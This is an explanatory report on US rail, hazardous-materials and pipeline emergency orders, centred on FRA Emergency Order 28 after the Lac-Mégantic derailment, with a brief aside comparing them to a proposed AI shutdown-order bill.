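# Emergency Orders After Rail and Pipeline Disasters, and What Industry-Wide Orders Would Mean for AI Developers

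## What is an emergency order, and how can it come before a hearing?

Early on July 6, 2013, an unattended train with 72 tank cars of crude oil rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where it derailed and exploded. Twenty-seven days later, the US government issued new orders to every railroad on the national network about how to park trains loaded with dangerous cargo.

An emergency order is a binding government order that takes effect before the companies it binds have had a hearing. One example is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement* (2013), usually called Emergency Order 28. A railroad that disagreed with it could ask for a review, but only after the order had come out. It was an industry-wide order, which applies to every company of a described kind, whether or not each has done anything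 wrong. Nearly all of the railroads it bound had no part in the accident that prompted it. A single-company order names one company because of its own accident, condition or conduct.

### The two agencies

Two agencies inside the US Department of Transportation ("the department") do most of this work. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which Congress created in 1966, regulates railroad safety. It sets minimum standards for track, signals, equipment, operating practices and the carriage of hazardous materials by rail. About 400 inspectors check compliance, according to the department's *Federal Railroad Administration* page. The agency is small, and its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* provide for 997 full-time positions, 684 of them in the railroad safety office. When the FRA estimated the paperwork that Emergency Order 28 would create, it counted some 655 railroads and 100,000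 affected employees. The agency reported more than 70,000 inspections in *Trump's Transportation Department Ramps Up Rail Safety Enforcement* (2026), but it acknowledged in 2013 that its inspectors see only a small percentage of trains.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates the companies that own and operate about 3.3 million miles of pipeline, according to its *Pipeline Safety Is a Shared Responsibility*. It also regulates dangerous cargo that travels by other means, nearly a million shipments a day by land, sea and air, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration* page. An oil train therefore falls under both PHMSA and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). FRA oversees the brakes, the track and the crew. PHMSA writes the rules for classifying the oil, which bind both the railroad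 and the offeror, the company that hands over the cargo.

The statutes give the emergency powers to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated them to the heads of the two agencies. The Secretary can still issue an order directly, and has done so.

### Four tools

A regulator has, broadly, four tools for changing what companies do: a rule, a single-company order, an industry-wide emergency order and a safety advisory. FRA used all but the single-company order in response to the Lac-Mégantic accident, which gives a fair idea of how the speeds of the other three compare.

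US agencies ordinarily regulate by making rules. An agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final text, a process known as notice-and-comment rulemaking. A rule binds everyone it describes until the agency changes it, but making one is slow. The U.S. Code's *General authority* section on railroads limits a safety proceeding to 12 months, counted from when the proceeding starts. The permanent rule on parked trains, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Securement of Unattended Equipment* (2015), came out 25 months after the derailment, and much of it repeated requirements that railroads had been following since 2013 under the emergency order. Pipeline rules can take longer still. In June 2016 Congress gave the department power to issue emergency orders to pipeline companies and allowed 270 days for final regulations on how to use it. PHMSA issued those regulations,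 *Pipeline Safety* (2019), in October of that year.

The single-company order is narrower and can be much quicker. PHMSA can issue a corrective action order to the operator of a hazardous pipeline. Officials first weigh factors such as the age and make of the pipe, what flows through it, the terrain it crosses and how many people live nearby. They can then tell the operator to shut the line, run it under restrictions, or inspect, test, repair or replace it. Normally the operator gets notice and a chance at a hearing first. If delay would probably lead to serious harm, PHMSA may issue the order at once and offer the hearing as soon as practicable afterwards. An order issued this way is already an emergency order, though it binds only one company. The timing of the hearing and the number of companies bound are therefore separate choices.

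An industry-wide emergency order applies as broadly as a rule and works nearly as quickly as an urgent corrective action order. FRA issued Emergency Order 28 on August 2, 2013, told railroads to start work on it immediately, and gave them until September 1 to finish, 57 days after the accident. A violation could carry a penalty of up to $105,000. FRA could also remove individuals from safety-sensitive work if their violations showed they were unfit for it, ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction, and pursue criminal penalties against anyone who knowingly falsified a required report. In its press release, which the rail union SMART Union (2013) reposted, FRA called the order a "mandatory directive to the rail industry".

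A safety advisory is a published recommendation that binds nobody. FRA and PHMSA jointly issued one with eight recommended actions on the same day as the order, according to Mineral Law Blog's *Train Explosion Drives Federal Railroad Administration to Issue New Regulations*. Unlike the order, it addressed the shippers of the oil as well as the railroads. It recommended sampling and testing crude oil so that shippers would classify it properly, and it recommended that railroads review their crew sizes. After the same accident, the Canadian regulator went further and set crew sizes by binding order for trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. FRA at the same time called an emergency meeting of its advisory committee of railroads, unions, shippers and others to consider which of the recommendations should become regulations.

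| Tool | Speed | Whom it binds | Penalty for ignoring it | When companies get a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Often years; 25 months after Lac-Mégantic | Every company of the described kind, until the agency changes the rule | Civil fines | Before: written comments and, for rail rules, a chance to speak |
| Single-company order (PHMSA's corrective action order) | At once if delay would be dangerous; otherwise after notice | One named pipeline operator | Civil fines | Normally before; afterwards in urgent cases |
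| Industry-wide emergency order | At once; 27 days after Lac-Mégantic | Every company of the described kind, while the emergency lasts | Up to $105,000 per violation under Emergency Order 28, with other sanctions | Afterwards, if a company petitions for review |
| Safety advisory | At once; the same day as Emergency Order 28 | Nobody | None | No hearing, since there is nothing to contest |

An advisory is quick to issue and takes away nobody's rights, but companies may ignore it. FRA had some reason to expect that in 2013. Binding rules on hand brakes already existed, and inspectors had recorded nearly 4,950 defects under them since January 2010. That count does not give the rate at which railroads broke the rules, but so many breaches of binding rules made it doubtful that a voluntary advisory would achieve much.

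### Why the hearing normally comes first

By default, US law requires the Secretary of Transportation to hold a hearing when making a railroad safety regulation or issuing a safety order, and to let people comment in person as well as in writing. The August 2013 order was instead issued before a hearing.

"Hearing" refers to two different procedures here. Before issuing a rule, an agency holds a public consultation, mostly on paper, under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. The review that follows an emergency order falls under section 554 of the same act and is much closer to a trial. In pipeline cases, an administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the executive branch, takes evidence from both sides and makes a written record. A company under an emergency order therefore has no say beforehand but can get a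 more thorough review afterward.

One reason to hear people first is fairness. The Constitution forbids the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which at its simplest means telling people what the government intends and letting them answer. Another reason is accuracy, because companies know their own equipment and an official who has not heard from them is more likely to order something useless or harmful. A third is that the public doesn't elect a regulator's staff, and the comment period is its main chance to influence a rule before it binds anyone.

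Public comments changed the pipeline regulations. PHMSA first issued them as a temporary version that took effect without prior comment, because Congress had told it to hurry, and several trade associations objected to this. It then received eight comments, most of them broadly supportive. Under the temporary version, a PHMSA official could refuse a formal hearing to a company whose petition failed to state which material facts it disputed. Industry groups objected, and one of them, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, pointed out that just after an accident even the operator may know only some of the facts, so a company could lose its hearing for lacking information it could not have had. In response, PHMSA changed the final text to send every petition that requests a formal hearing to an administrative law judge, and to state that the agency must prove its case. These commenters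 had an interest in making orders harder to defend, but the point about missing facts is a good one, and it applies to any order that a regulator writes in the weeks after a disaster.

### Why an emergency reverses the order of events

The main argument for issuing an order before a hearing is that people could be harmed while waiting for one. The pipeline statute defines an imminent hazard as a condition substantially likely to cause serious harm before a formal proceeding could reasonably be finished, so whether a danger qualifies depends partly on how long the ordinary procedure takes. The rail statute does not include this test. The U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* section lets the Secretary "immediately" order restrictions and prohibitions, without regard to the usual hearing requirement, when an unsafe condition or practice creates an emergency.

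Hazardous cargo is the clearest example of why an order may need to come before a hearing. Until Congress changed the law in 2005, the department could not stop a hazardous shipment on its own authority, even when it found an imminent hazard. It had to ask the Justice Department to sue the company and seek a restraining order or an injunction. PHMSA explained that the cargo had usually reached its destination before a court could act.

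The argument fits parked trains less well. Railroads had been leaving loaded trains unattended for years, and FRA took nearly four weeks to write its order, then allowed another 30 days for compliance. FRA could have consulted briefly in that time, but it could not have completed a full rulemaking. Traffic was also rising fast, from about 65,600 carloads of crude oil in 2011 to about 257,450 in 2012, according to the order. In a case like this, the choice is between an imperfect order within weeks and a better-informed rule perhaps two years later.

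An order can legally come before a hearing because the hearing still follows and the order has limits. The order may do only what is needed to remove or reduce the hazard. If a railroad petitions for review and the review is still unfinished 30 days after the order was issued, the order lapses unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues. Before it issues a pipeline order, PHMSA must consider the effects on public safety, the economy, national security and continuity of service, and consult other agencies and experts as it finds appropriate. The industry asked for a fixed list of whom PHMSA would consult, but PHMSA declined because, it said, no two emergencies are alike. If a pipeline order lasts more than 365 days, PHMSA must check whether the hazard still exists and, if it does, begin an ordinary rulemaking. PHMSA has said explicitly that an emergency order is no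 substitute for notice and comment.

In an actual or impending emergency, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, the Secretary may also waive a rail safety rule without prior notice or comment. The waiver can last at most 60 days, and renewing it requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An emergency order has no fixed end date and can stay in force as long as the emergency lasts.

None of these limits gives a company back what it spent complying with a mistaken order, and that can be a lot. FRA put the annual paperwork burden of Emergency Order 28 at 1,981,133 hours. Spread evenly, that would be about 3,000 hours for each railroad, although the big carriers presumably bore most of it. If a regulator waits when it should have acted, the harm falls on other people, in this case those who live beside the tracks, and no later petition can undo an explosion. Anyone who thinks a regulator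 should act first is in effect judging that waiting wrongly is worse than acting wrongly, which is easier to defend when the possible harm is deaths and the possible waste is staff time.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but asking would not suspend the order. As drafted, the order would go to "the covered entity at issue", the company whose system was involved. Rail regulators have issued emergency orders that bound a whole industry at once, and pipeline law also allows them.

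## What must the government find before it can issue one?

Congress has given the Secretary of Transportation three separate powers to issue emergency orders, for railroads, hazardous materials and pipelines. Before using any of them, an official must find that something unsafe is creating a serious danger, but does not have to find that a company broke a rule. The order may go only as far as necessary to abate (remove or reduce) the danger. The powers differ mainly in how imminent the danger must be, whom an order can cover, and how much the regulator has to explain.

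### Railroads

The railroad power, the oldest, dates from 1970. Under section 20104 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must decide that an unsafe condition or practice, or several together, has created an "emergency situation" that could kill or injure people or do significant harm to the environment. The decision must be based on testing, inspection, investigation or research under the railroad safety chapter. Congress added environmental harm in 2008, but property damage alone still doesn't count.

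The Secretary may then order whatever "restrictions and prohibitions" are necessary to abate the situation. FRA has read those words broadly. Emergency Order 28 barred railroads from leaving certain trains unattended until they had a written plan for doing so, which is plainly a prohibition. But the order also required railroads to adopt new procedures, such as having crews report to the dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set. The statute does not mention positive duties like these, though a lawyer could argue that almost any duty can be rewritten as a ban on running trains without performing it.

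The order must describe the danger and explain how a company can obtain relief. The Secretary does not have to consult anyone first, or weigh what the order will cost or how it will disrupt service.

This statute also lets a railroad employee sue in federal district court to compel an order if the Secretary's failure to issue one, "without any reasonable basis", may expose the employee to imminent physical injury on the job. The court can review that failure only under the Administrative Procedure Act's general standards for agency decisions, which are deferential. People who live beside the tracks have no such right under this section, and the hazardous-materials and pipeline emergency powers include no equivalent.

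### Hazardous materials

Before issuing an emergency order on hazardous materials under section 5121(d) of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must determine that a violation of the law or its regulations, or an unsafe condition or practice, "constitutes or is causing an imminent hazard". Section 5102(5) defines that term, and the harms it covers are death, serious illness, severe personal injury, and substantial endangerment to health, property or the environment.

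The Secretary can choose among restrictions, prohibitions, recalls and out-of-service orders. An out-of-service order keeps a train, truck, tank or package where it is until someone meets stated conditions. The law covers companies that ship and carry the cargo, companies that repair and test containers, and federal, state and tribal bodies that do the same work.

For oil trains, FRA used the railroad power to address how railroads parked them. The Secretary used the hazardous-materials power, which plainly covers shippers, to address how oil companies classified their crude. The Department of Transportation's *Amended and Restated Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order*, from March 2014, applied to everyone who offered crude oil for rail transport in tank cars or carried it, along with their officers, employees, subcontractors and agents.

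The head of an agency within the department can make the finding in the Secretary's place. The regulation, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces in *Emergency orders* (2022), requires that official to state the basis for the order in writing.

An inspector needs much less to stop a single shipment. The inspector can remove a package from transport on an "objectively reasonable and articulable belief" that it may pose an imminent hazard, and must write down the reasons at the time. If the inspection finds no such hazard, the department must help the shipment resume. The power covers only a package or related packages in one shipment, so it could not change how a whole industry behaves.

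### Pipelines

The pipeline power is in section 60117 of the U.S. Code's pipeline provisions, titled *Administrative*. Congress added it in 2016 as subsection (o), and PHMSA's 2019 regulations cite it that way. A December 2020 law inserted a new subsection near the top of the section, which moved the power to subsection (p), where it was as of June 2026.

The test is almost the same as for hazardous cargo: an unsafe condition or practice, or a combination of them, must constitute or be causing an imminent hazard. PHMSA has given three examples of what might qualify:

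- a natural disaster that affects many pipelines in one region
- a serious flaw in pipe or other equipment
- an accident that reveals an unsafe practice across the industry

An order can bind only the owners and operators of gas or hazardous liquid pipelines. PHMSA's temporary regulations had used the phrase "affected entities", which the agency narrowed after Chaparral Energy, an oil company, pointed out that the term was undefined. If a mill sold defective pipe, PHMSA could order every operator using the pipe to test it or lower the pressure, but it could not use this power against the mill.

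Congress allowed pipeline orders to include "safety measures" as well as restrictions and prohibitions. They can therefore require companies to take action, a power that is in doubt under the railroad law.

In exchange, PHMSA has to explain more. It must weigh an order's wider effects before issuing it and state in the order how it took them into account. In the order, it must also explain how it fitted the terms to the hazard and why its tools for dealing with one operator at a time would not be enough. Those tools are the corrective action order and the safety order. The safety order deals with slower threats to a pipe's soundness, and PHMSA can issue one only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The U.S. Code also bars PHMSA from using an emergency order to amend its regulations.

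### The three powers compared

| | Railroads | Hazardous materials | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in title 49 | Section 20104 | Section 5121(d); definition in 5102(5) | Section 60117(p), formerly (o) |
| Trigger | An unsafe condition or practice causes an "emergency situation involving a hazard" | A violation, or an unsafe condition or practice, "constitutes or is causing an imminent hazard" | An unsafe condition or practice "constitutes or is causing an imminent hazard" |
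| Harm that counts | Death, personal injury, significant harm to the environment | Death, serious illness, severe injury, substantial endangerment to health, property or the environment | The same as for hazardous materials |
| Whom it can bind | Railroads; the section itself lists nobody | Shippers, carriers, and those who make, repair or test containers | Owners and operators of gas and hazardous liquid pipelines |
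| What it can order | Restrictions and prohibitions | Restrictions, prohibitions, recalls, out-of-service orders | Restrictions, prohibitions, safety measures |
| Limit | What is necessary to abate the situation | Only what is necessary to abate the hazard | Only what is necessary to abate the hazard |
| Duty to consult or weigh effects | None in the section | None in the subsection | Must weigh safety, the economy, national security and service; consults as it finds appropriate |
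| Maximum civil penalty in 2026 | $36,439 per violation; $145,754 in aggravated cases | $102,348 per violation; $238,809 if it causes death, severe harm or substantial destruction of property | $272,926 per violation per day; $2,729,245 for a related series |
| How it ends | When the emergency ends, or 30 days after issue if a challenge is pending and the Secretary does not renew the finding | When the department withdraws it, or 30 days after a petition if undecided and the department does not renew the finding | The same 30 days after a petition; PHMSA must also re-examine the hazard after 365 days |

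The Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) set the penalty amounts at the end of 2024. Agencies normally raise their penalties every year in line with inflation, but Stars Hazmat's *PHMSA Civil Penalty Amounts Will Not Increase for 2026* (2026) explains that a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price figure needed for the calculation. In April 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to keep using the 2025 levels, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

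The higher railroad figure applies when gross negligence or a pattern of repeated violations has caused death, injury or an imminent hazard of either. That maximum was $105,000 when FRA cited it in 2013. Under all three laws, each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so the total can grow quickly. But the pipeline law caps the total for a related series of violations at about $2.7 million, which is small for a large operator, and the fine alone may not make such a company comply.

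### Comparing the hazard with the length of a proceeding

In the hazardous-materials and pipeline laws, a hazard is "imminent" if there is a substantial likelihood of serious harm before a formal proceeding could finish. The government does not have to show that disaster is only days away.

The comparison is older than the emergency-order power. Under a 1983 regulation, which J. J. Keller also reproduces, the same comparison determines when PHMSA may go to court to stop a hazardous shipment.

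Suppose a hazard has the same 2% chance of causing a disaster each month. The chance of getting through three months safely is 0.98³, or about 94%, so the chance of at least one disaster in that time is about 6%. Over 24 months, it rises to about 38%. In general, for a monthly chance *p* and a proceeding that lasts *n* months, the chance of a disaster before the proceeding ends is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

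| Monthly chance of disaster | Chance during a 3-month proceeding | Chance during a 24-month proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 2% | 6% | 38% |
| 10% | 27% | 92% |

The danger on any given day is the same in both columns, and only the length of the alternative proceeding differs. Neither statute gives a number for "substantial likelihood". If an official set the threshold at 25%, the 2% hazard would meet it over a 24-month proceeding but not over a 3-month one. The proceeding would have to last at least 15 months for that hazard to qualify. The 10% hazard would qualify in both cases. The length of the proceeding therefore matters most for slow dangers, which could go on for years before anything happens.

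Much then depends on which proceeding the official uses for the comparison. An enforcement case against one company might take a few months, while a rule for a whole industry often takes two years or more. Lawyers usually reserve the word "formal" for proceedings that resemble a trial and class notice-and-comment rulemaking as informal. On that reading, the official would use the shorter period.

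PHMSA has left the question somewhat open for pipelines. Its temporary regulations referred to a formal "administrative" proceeding. The American Gas Association, a trade group, pointed out that Congress had not used that word. PHMSA deleted it and explained that the comparison is with a formal proceeding "whatever its form", which includes lawsuits and perhaps rulemaking. When a danger is spread across hundreds of companies, the realistic alternative to an emergency order is a rule, so rulemaking seems the more sensible comparison, but the statute does not settle the matter.

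One objection with some merit is that the test rewards slow agencies. An agency that takes three years to write a rule can call more hazards imminent than an agency that takes one, and can then skip the hearing because of its own delay. The definition guards against the most obvious abuse by referring to the "reasonably foreseeable" completion date, so an official can't simply assume the rule will take as long as possible. A faster rulemaking process is probably a better remedy than a stricter emergency test, which would leave people exposed to the hazard while the agency finished its rule, no matter whose fault the delay was.

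The statutes also require less certainty than the arithmetic suggests. The 1983 regulation requires a substantial likelihood that death, serious illness or severe injury "will result", while the two statutes require only a substantial likelihood that harm "may occur". The statutes also count "substantial endangerment" as a harm in its own right. On a plain reading, people can be endangered without being hurt, so a practice that exposes a town to the risk of an explosion might qualify even if the explosion is unlikely.

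### How the railroad test differs

Under the railroad law, FRA must find an "emergency situation" and "a hazard" of death, injury or significant environmental harm. Section 20104 does not define either phrase. FRA doesn't have to estimate how long a rule would take, so the 2% hazard in the example could support a railroad order whether the alternative took 3 months or 24, if FRA could reasonably call the situation an emergency.

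The U.S. Code defines "emergency situation" in its provision on waiving railroad safety rules during a crisis. There, the term covers only natural or manmade disasters such as hurricanes, terrorist acts and chemical releases. That definition applies only to the waiver provision. For emergency orders, the law requires an unsafe "condition or practice", so a practice that an industry has followed for years can be enough.

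The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) based Emergency Order 28 on the derailment at Lac-Mégantic and on the practice of leaving loaded trains unattended without securing them properly. The derailment happened outside the United States, and Canadian investigators had not yet settled its cause. FRA's evidence for the practice was the thousands of defects its inspectors had recorded. The agency also listed four serious derailments of ethanol trains since 2009, while acknowledging that none involved a runaway train. Those accidents showed how bad a fire could be but provided little evidence of how often parked trains roll away.

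In the same order, FRA called moving hazardous materials by rail generally "extremely safe". It counted only 20 accidents with a release among about 2.2 million shipments in 2011, or roughly one in 110,000. FRA could still find an emergency because the railroad law sets no minimum probability, and because one accident of this kind could destroy the center of a town. Under the imminent-hazard test, FRA would have had to argue that another such accident was substantially likely before it could finish a rule, or that the exposure of towns along the line was itself a substantial endangerment.

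The imminent-hazard test can also cover a practice, as the crude-oil order of 2014 shows. The department found that shippers were assigning some oil to too low a packing group, the danger grade that determines what container a cargo needs. It named three recent accidents, including one at Casselton, North Dakota, where an oil train struck a car from a derailed grain train. Misclassification had not caused that collision, but the department was concerned that a wrong grade can put dangerous oil in a weaker tank car and give firefighters the wrong information, whatever causes the next derailment.

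When the emergency is an industry practice, such as the way railroads park trains, it may not end on its own as a flood does. Two years passed between Emergency Order 28 and FRA's permanent rule, a long time for an emergency in the ordinary sense of the word, and the railroad law sets no date by which FRA must reconsider an order.

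## What did Emergency Order 28 require after the Lac-Mégantic derailment?

FRA wrote Emergency Order 28 before Canadian investigators had finished their work, so it relied on a preliminary account of the accident. The investigators published their final report on August 19, 2014 (UPI, 2014), more than a year after railroads had started following the order. Some of the order's figures turned out to be wrong. Readers can also use the final report to judge how much each requirement would have helped.

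### The accident

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* gives the full sequence of events. The Board investigates accidents but does not assign fault.

On the evening of July 5, 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) freight train was heading east through Quebec with 72 tank cars of crude oil from North Dakota. MMA was a small railroad with about 510 miles of track in Quebec, Maine and Vermont. One engineer ran the train alone. At about 10:50 p.m. he parked it on the main track at Nantes, on a slope that runs down to Lac-Mégantic seven miles away, and left it for another engineer to pick up in the morning.

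Air brakes or hand brakes can hold a parked train. Air brakes press shoes against the wheels with compressed air, which a running locomotive has to keep supplying. Hand brakes are mechanical, and a worker sets each one by turning a wheel on the car. The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, but none on the tank cars. He left the lead locomotive running with its air brakes on. Railway rules required that the hand brakes hold the train by themselves and that a test confirm it, but he ran the test with the locomotive air brakes still applied, so it couldn't show whether the hand brakes were enough.

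The lead locomotive had been smoking badly. After an engine failure in October 2012, MMA's shop had repaired it with an epoxy-like material that was too weak for the repair. Oil collected in the turbocharger and caught fire at about 11:40 p.m. Firefighters shut the engine down and switched off the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. MMA sent a track foreman with no background in running locomotives, and everyone then left the site.

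With no locomotive supplying air, the pressure fell by about one pound per square inch a minute. The tank cars' brakes come on automatically when the pressure drops quickly, but this leak was too slow to trigger them. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the center of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15. About six million liters of oil spilled, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

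The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* lists 18 causes and contributing factors. The Board's chair, Wendy Tadros, said the chain of causes "goes far beyond the actions of any single person". MMA had trained and supervised its crews poorly, especially on hand brakes. The Quebec office of Transport Canada, the regulator, had for years classed MMA as a higher-risk company but did not always check that the railway had fixed recurring problems, including how it parked trains.

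The order's account of these events was close but not exact. FRA reported 42 people dead and five missing, which together match the final toll of 47. It put the grade at Nantes at about 1.2 percent, while the Board's survey found an average of 0.92 percent under the parked train. FRA also counted one derailed box car, while the Board counted two because it included a car standing in the yard that the wreck knocked over.

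### How much force it took to hold the train

Gravity pulls a parked train downhill with a force roughly equal to its weight multiplied by the grade. With the order's figures of 10,000 tons and a 1.2 percent grade, the pull is 1.2 percent of 20 million pounds, or 240,000 pounds. The actual train weighed 10,287 tons but stood on a gentler slope, so the pull was smaller. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's engineering laboratory calculated that pull, then measured how much force the brakes could produce by replacing the brake shoes on the surviving locomotives and tank cars with force sensors.

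| | Pounds of force |
|---|---|
| Downhill pull on the train | 188,869 |
| Rolling resistance (friction that helps hold a stationary train) | 42,177 |
| Force the brakes had to supply | 146,692 |
| Seven hand brakes | 48,583 |
| Locomotive air brakes at full pressure | 215,546 |
| Hand brakes and air brakes together at full pressure | 264,129 |
| Locomotive air brakes when the train began to roll | 97,472 |
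| Hand brakes and air brakes together when the train began to roll | 146,055 |

The hand brakes supplied a third of the force needed to hold the train. With full air pressure the train was safe by a wide margin, and it began to roll when the combined force of the air and hand brakes fell just below the calculated requirement. That close match depends partly on the laboratory's assumed rolling resistance of 4.1 pounds per ton, from a plausible range of 4 to 6. At 6 pounds per ton, the brakes would have needed to supply about 127,000 pounds of force, still far more than the hand brakes provided.

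The Board concluded that holding the train with hand brakes alone would have taken at least 17 of them, and possibly as many as 26, depending on how hard the engineer turned each one. MMA required at least nine for a train of that length. It let crews count locomotive hand brakes toward the nine, even though a hand brake on these locomotives presses only two of the 12 brake shoes, while one on a tank car normally presses all eight.

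The engineer was therefore two hand brakes short of his company's rule, but following the rule would not have saved the town. Two more on tank cars would have added about 24,000 pounds of braking force, which would have delayed the runaway by about ten minutes at the rate the air was leaking.

### The six requirements

The Federal Railroad Administration ordered every railroad on the national network to do the following.

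1. Keep someone with any train carrying a listed quantity of dangerous cargo on main track or a main-line siding, unless the railroad has written a plan that identifies where and when it may leave such trains unattended. The plan must justify each case on safety grounds, and the railroad must notify FRA before using it.
2. When leaving such a train, lock the locomotive cab or remove and secure the reverser, the lever that sets the direction of travel. The crew must tell the dispatcher how many hand brakes they set, along with the train's weight and length, the slope, the weather and the type of equipment. The dispatcher must record this, and a qualified employee must confirm that it meets the railroad's requirements.
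3. Review the number of hand brakes that crews must set on unattended trains and the way crews check that the number is enough, and change both if necessary.
4. Have crews discuss securement, meaning how they will stop the equipment from rolling away, before any job that involves it.
5. Have a qualified employee inspect any equipment that emergency responders have been on, under or between before leaving it unattended again.
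6. Give notice of the order to every affected employee.

The September 1 deadline and the $105,000 maximum penalty applied to all six requirements. A railroad could petition for special approval of an alternative, which FRA's chief safety officer could grant without amending the order if he judged the alternative at least as safe. This was separate from formal review, because a railroad seeking special approval accepted the order and wanted only a different way of meeting its purpose.

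The order did not apply at Nantes, which is in Canada, but its fifth requirement closely fits what happened there, more so than the others. When FRA issued the order, it already knew that firefighters had been on the train. If a qualified employee had inspected the train after the fire, they would probably have noticed that no locomotive was running and that the tank cars had no hand brakes on.

The reporting rule might also have helped. The dispatcher on duty had secured trains at Nantes himself, but the engineer told him only that the train was secure. If the engineer had reported setting seven hand brakes, the dispatcher could have replied that the company's rule required nine. But nine was also too few, so the third requirement, to review the number, was needed as well.

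All six requirements concerned what employees did and said. None called for a physical barrier, such as a wheel chock (about 20 pounds) or a portable derail (about 40 pounds), which throws a runaway car off the track. In its August 2014 report, the Board recommended that Canadian railways add such physical defenses.

### Which trains the order covered

The first two requirements applied to trains carrying at least five tank cars of materials that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine or ammonia. They also applied to trains carrying at least 20 cars or portable tanks of any mix of those materials, flammable gases, flammable or combustible liquids, the more dangerous explosives and certain other hazardous substances.

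The crew of a train with four cars of chlorine and 15 of crude oil could park it without a plan, because it has fewer than five cars of poisonous material and only 19 cars in total. Adding one more car of either chlorine or crude oil would bring the total to 20, and both requirements would apply.

The limit of five cars is hard to reconcile with the accidents FRA described in the same order. In 2005, a collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, punctured one chlorine car, and the gas killed nine people. A train with four such cars still fell outside the order's first two requirements. Any numerical threshold excludes some dangerous trains, but FRA gave no reason in the order for setting the limits at five and 20.

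*Guidance on Emergency Order 28* (Herrmann, 2013), FRA's instructions to its inspectors, clarified which trains and track the order covered. A tank car holding residue counted as loaded, so a long train of "empties" returning to North Dakota would usually be covered. Rail yards, including any main track running through them, were exempt from the first two requirements. The third, fourth and fifth requirements applied to all freight trains on the general network, regardless of what they carried or where they stood.

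### Plans that FRA did not approve

Each railroad wrote its own plan. FRA did not specify how many hand brakes to set or where trains could park, and it stated that it did not intend to approve the plans. If FRA later found a plan's justification inadequate, the railroad had to keep someone with its trains until it corrected the plan.

This arrangement had practical advantages. FRA expected about 491 plans, and if it had needed to approve each one before September 1, railroads would have been left waiting with crews sitting in parked trains. A railroad also knows its own slopes and equipment. The right number of hand brakes depends on weight, grade, weather and the strength of the person setting them, so the Board's estimate for a single train ranged from 17 to 26. The default was also cautious, since a railroad that wrote no plan had to keep someone with the train.

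However, a bad plan could stay in use until an FRA inspector read it. Before the accident, Canadian railways had chosen very different rules for securing parked trains. MMA required nine hand brakes on a 72-car train. Canadian National instructed crews in mountain territory to avoid leaving trains on grades above 0.75 percent, and to set 40 percent of the hand brakes if they had to stop on a grade like the one at Nantes, or about 29 on a 72-car train. If FRA had left the choice entirely to companies, a railroad like MMA could have written its nine-brake rule into a plan.

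The guidance was meant to prevent that. Herrmann told inspectors to expect a detailed rationale and narrowly defined circumstances. If a railroad used a table to set the number of hand brakes, its plan was supposed to discuss the margin of safety and had to allow for differences in how hard people turn the brake. In the Board's later tests, an average tank-car hand brake gave about 6,920 pounds of holding force at 80 foot-pounds of effort and about 8,650 at 100. Workers typically apply an effort in that range.

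The guidance was weaker on two points. Another member of the same crew could do the verification, and the railroad did not have to record it. An inspector could therefore read what the crew had told the dispatcher but might be unable to tell whether anyone had checked it.

FRA's press release also described stricter requirements than the order contained. According to the release, which the Maine Department of Transportation's *Rail System Safety Report* (2013) reprints, railroads needed "authorization" to leave a train unattended and had to submit their plan to FRA. The order required only that they notify FRA and show the plan on request. A railroad that relied on the press release might have kept crews on trains while it waited for permission that FRA never meant to give.

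### Did the evidence support an emergency?

Whether FRA was right to find an emergency depends on how much weight its evidence can carry.

Inspectors recorded about 1,483 securement defects a year, but that count did not measure how often a broken rule let a train move. FRA's accident data were better for that. Human error caused 35.7 percent of train accidents from 2009 through 2012, and improper securement accounted for about 8.5 percent of the human-error accidents between 2011 and April 2013. Multiplying the two suggests that poor securement caused roughly 3 percent of train accidents, though the periods do not match exactly. FRA did not say how many of those trains carried dangerous cargo.

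Traffic growth is a stronger argument for acting quickly. Crude-oil carloads had roughly quadrupled in a year. If the chance of a runaway per parked train stayed the same, the expected number of runaways would have risen with traffic and kept rising during a two-year rulemaking.

There is some tension in FRA's reasoning about its rules. It stated that its existing regulations, "when followed", substantially reduced the risk, then found that "gaps in the regulatory scheme" had created the emergency. If the rules worked when followed, the obvious response was stricter enforcement. FRA's best answer is that it could inspect only a small share of trains, so it needed railroads to check themselves, which was the purpose of the dispatcher report. It also suspected that railroads' own rules might require too few hand brakes. The Board later found that MMA required nine where 17 or more were necessary,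 which strongly supported that suspicion, at least for one railroad.

By July 19 the Board had determined that the brakes were not strong enough to hold the train on the slope, and FRA knew about the fire and the shutdown. Investigators did not yet know why the brakes were too weak. The answers that emerged a year later, including too few hand brakes and a faulty test, did not make any of the six requirements look misplaced, which weakens the objection that the order came before anyone knew the cause.

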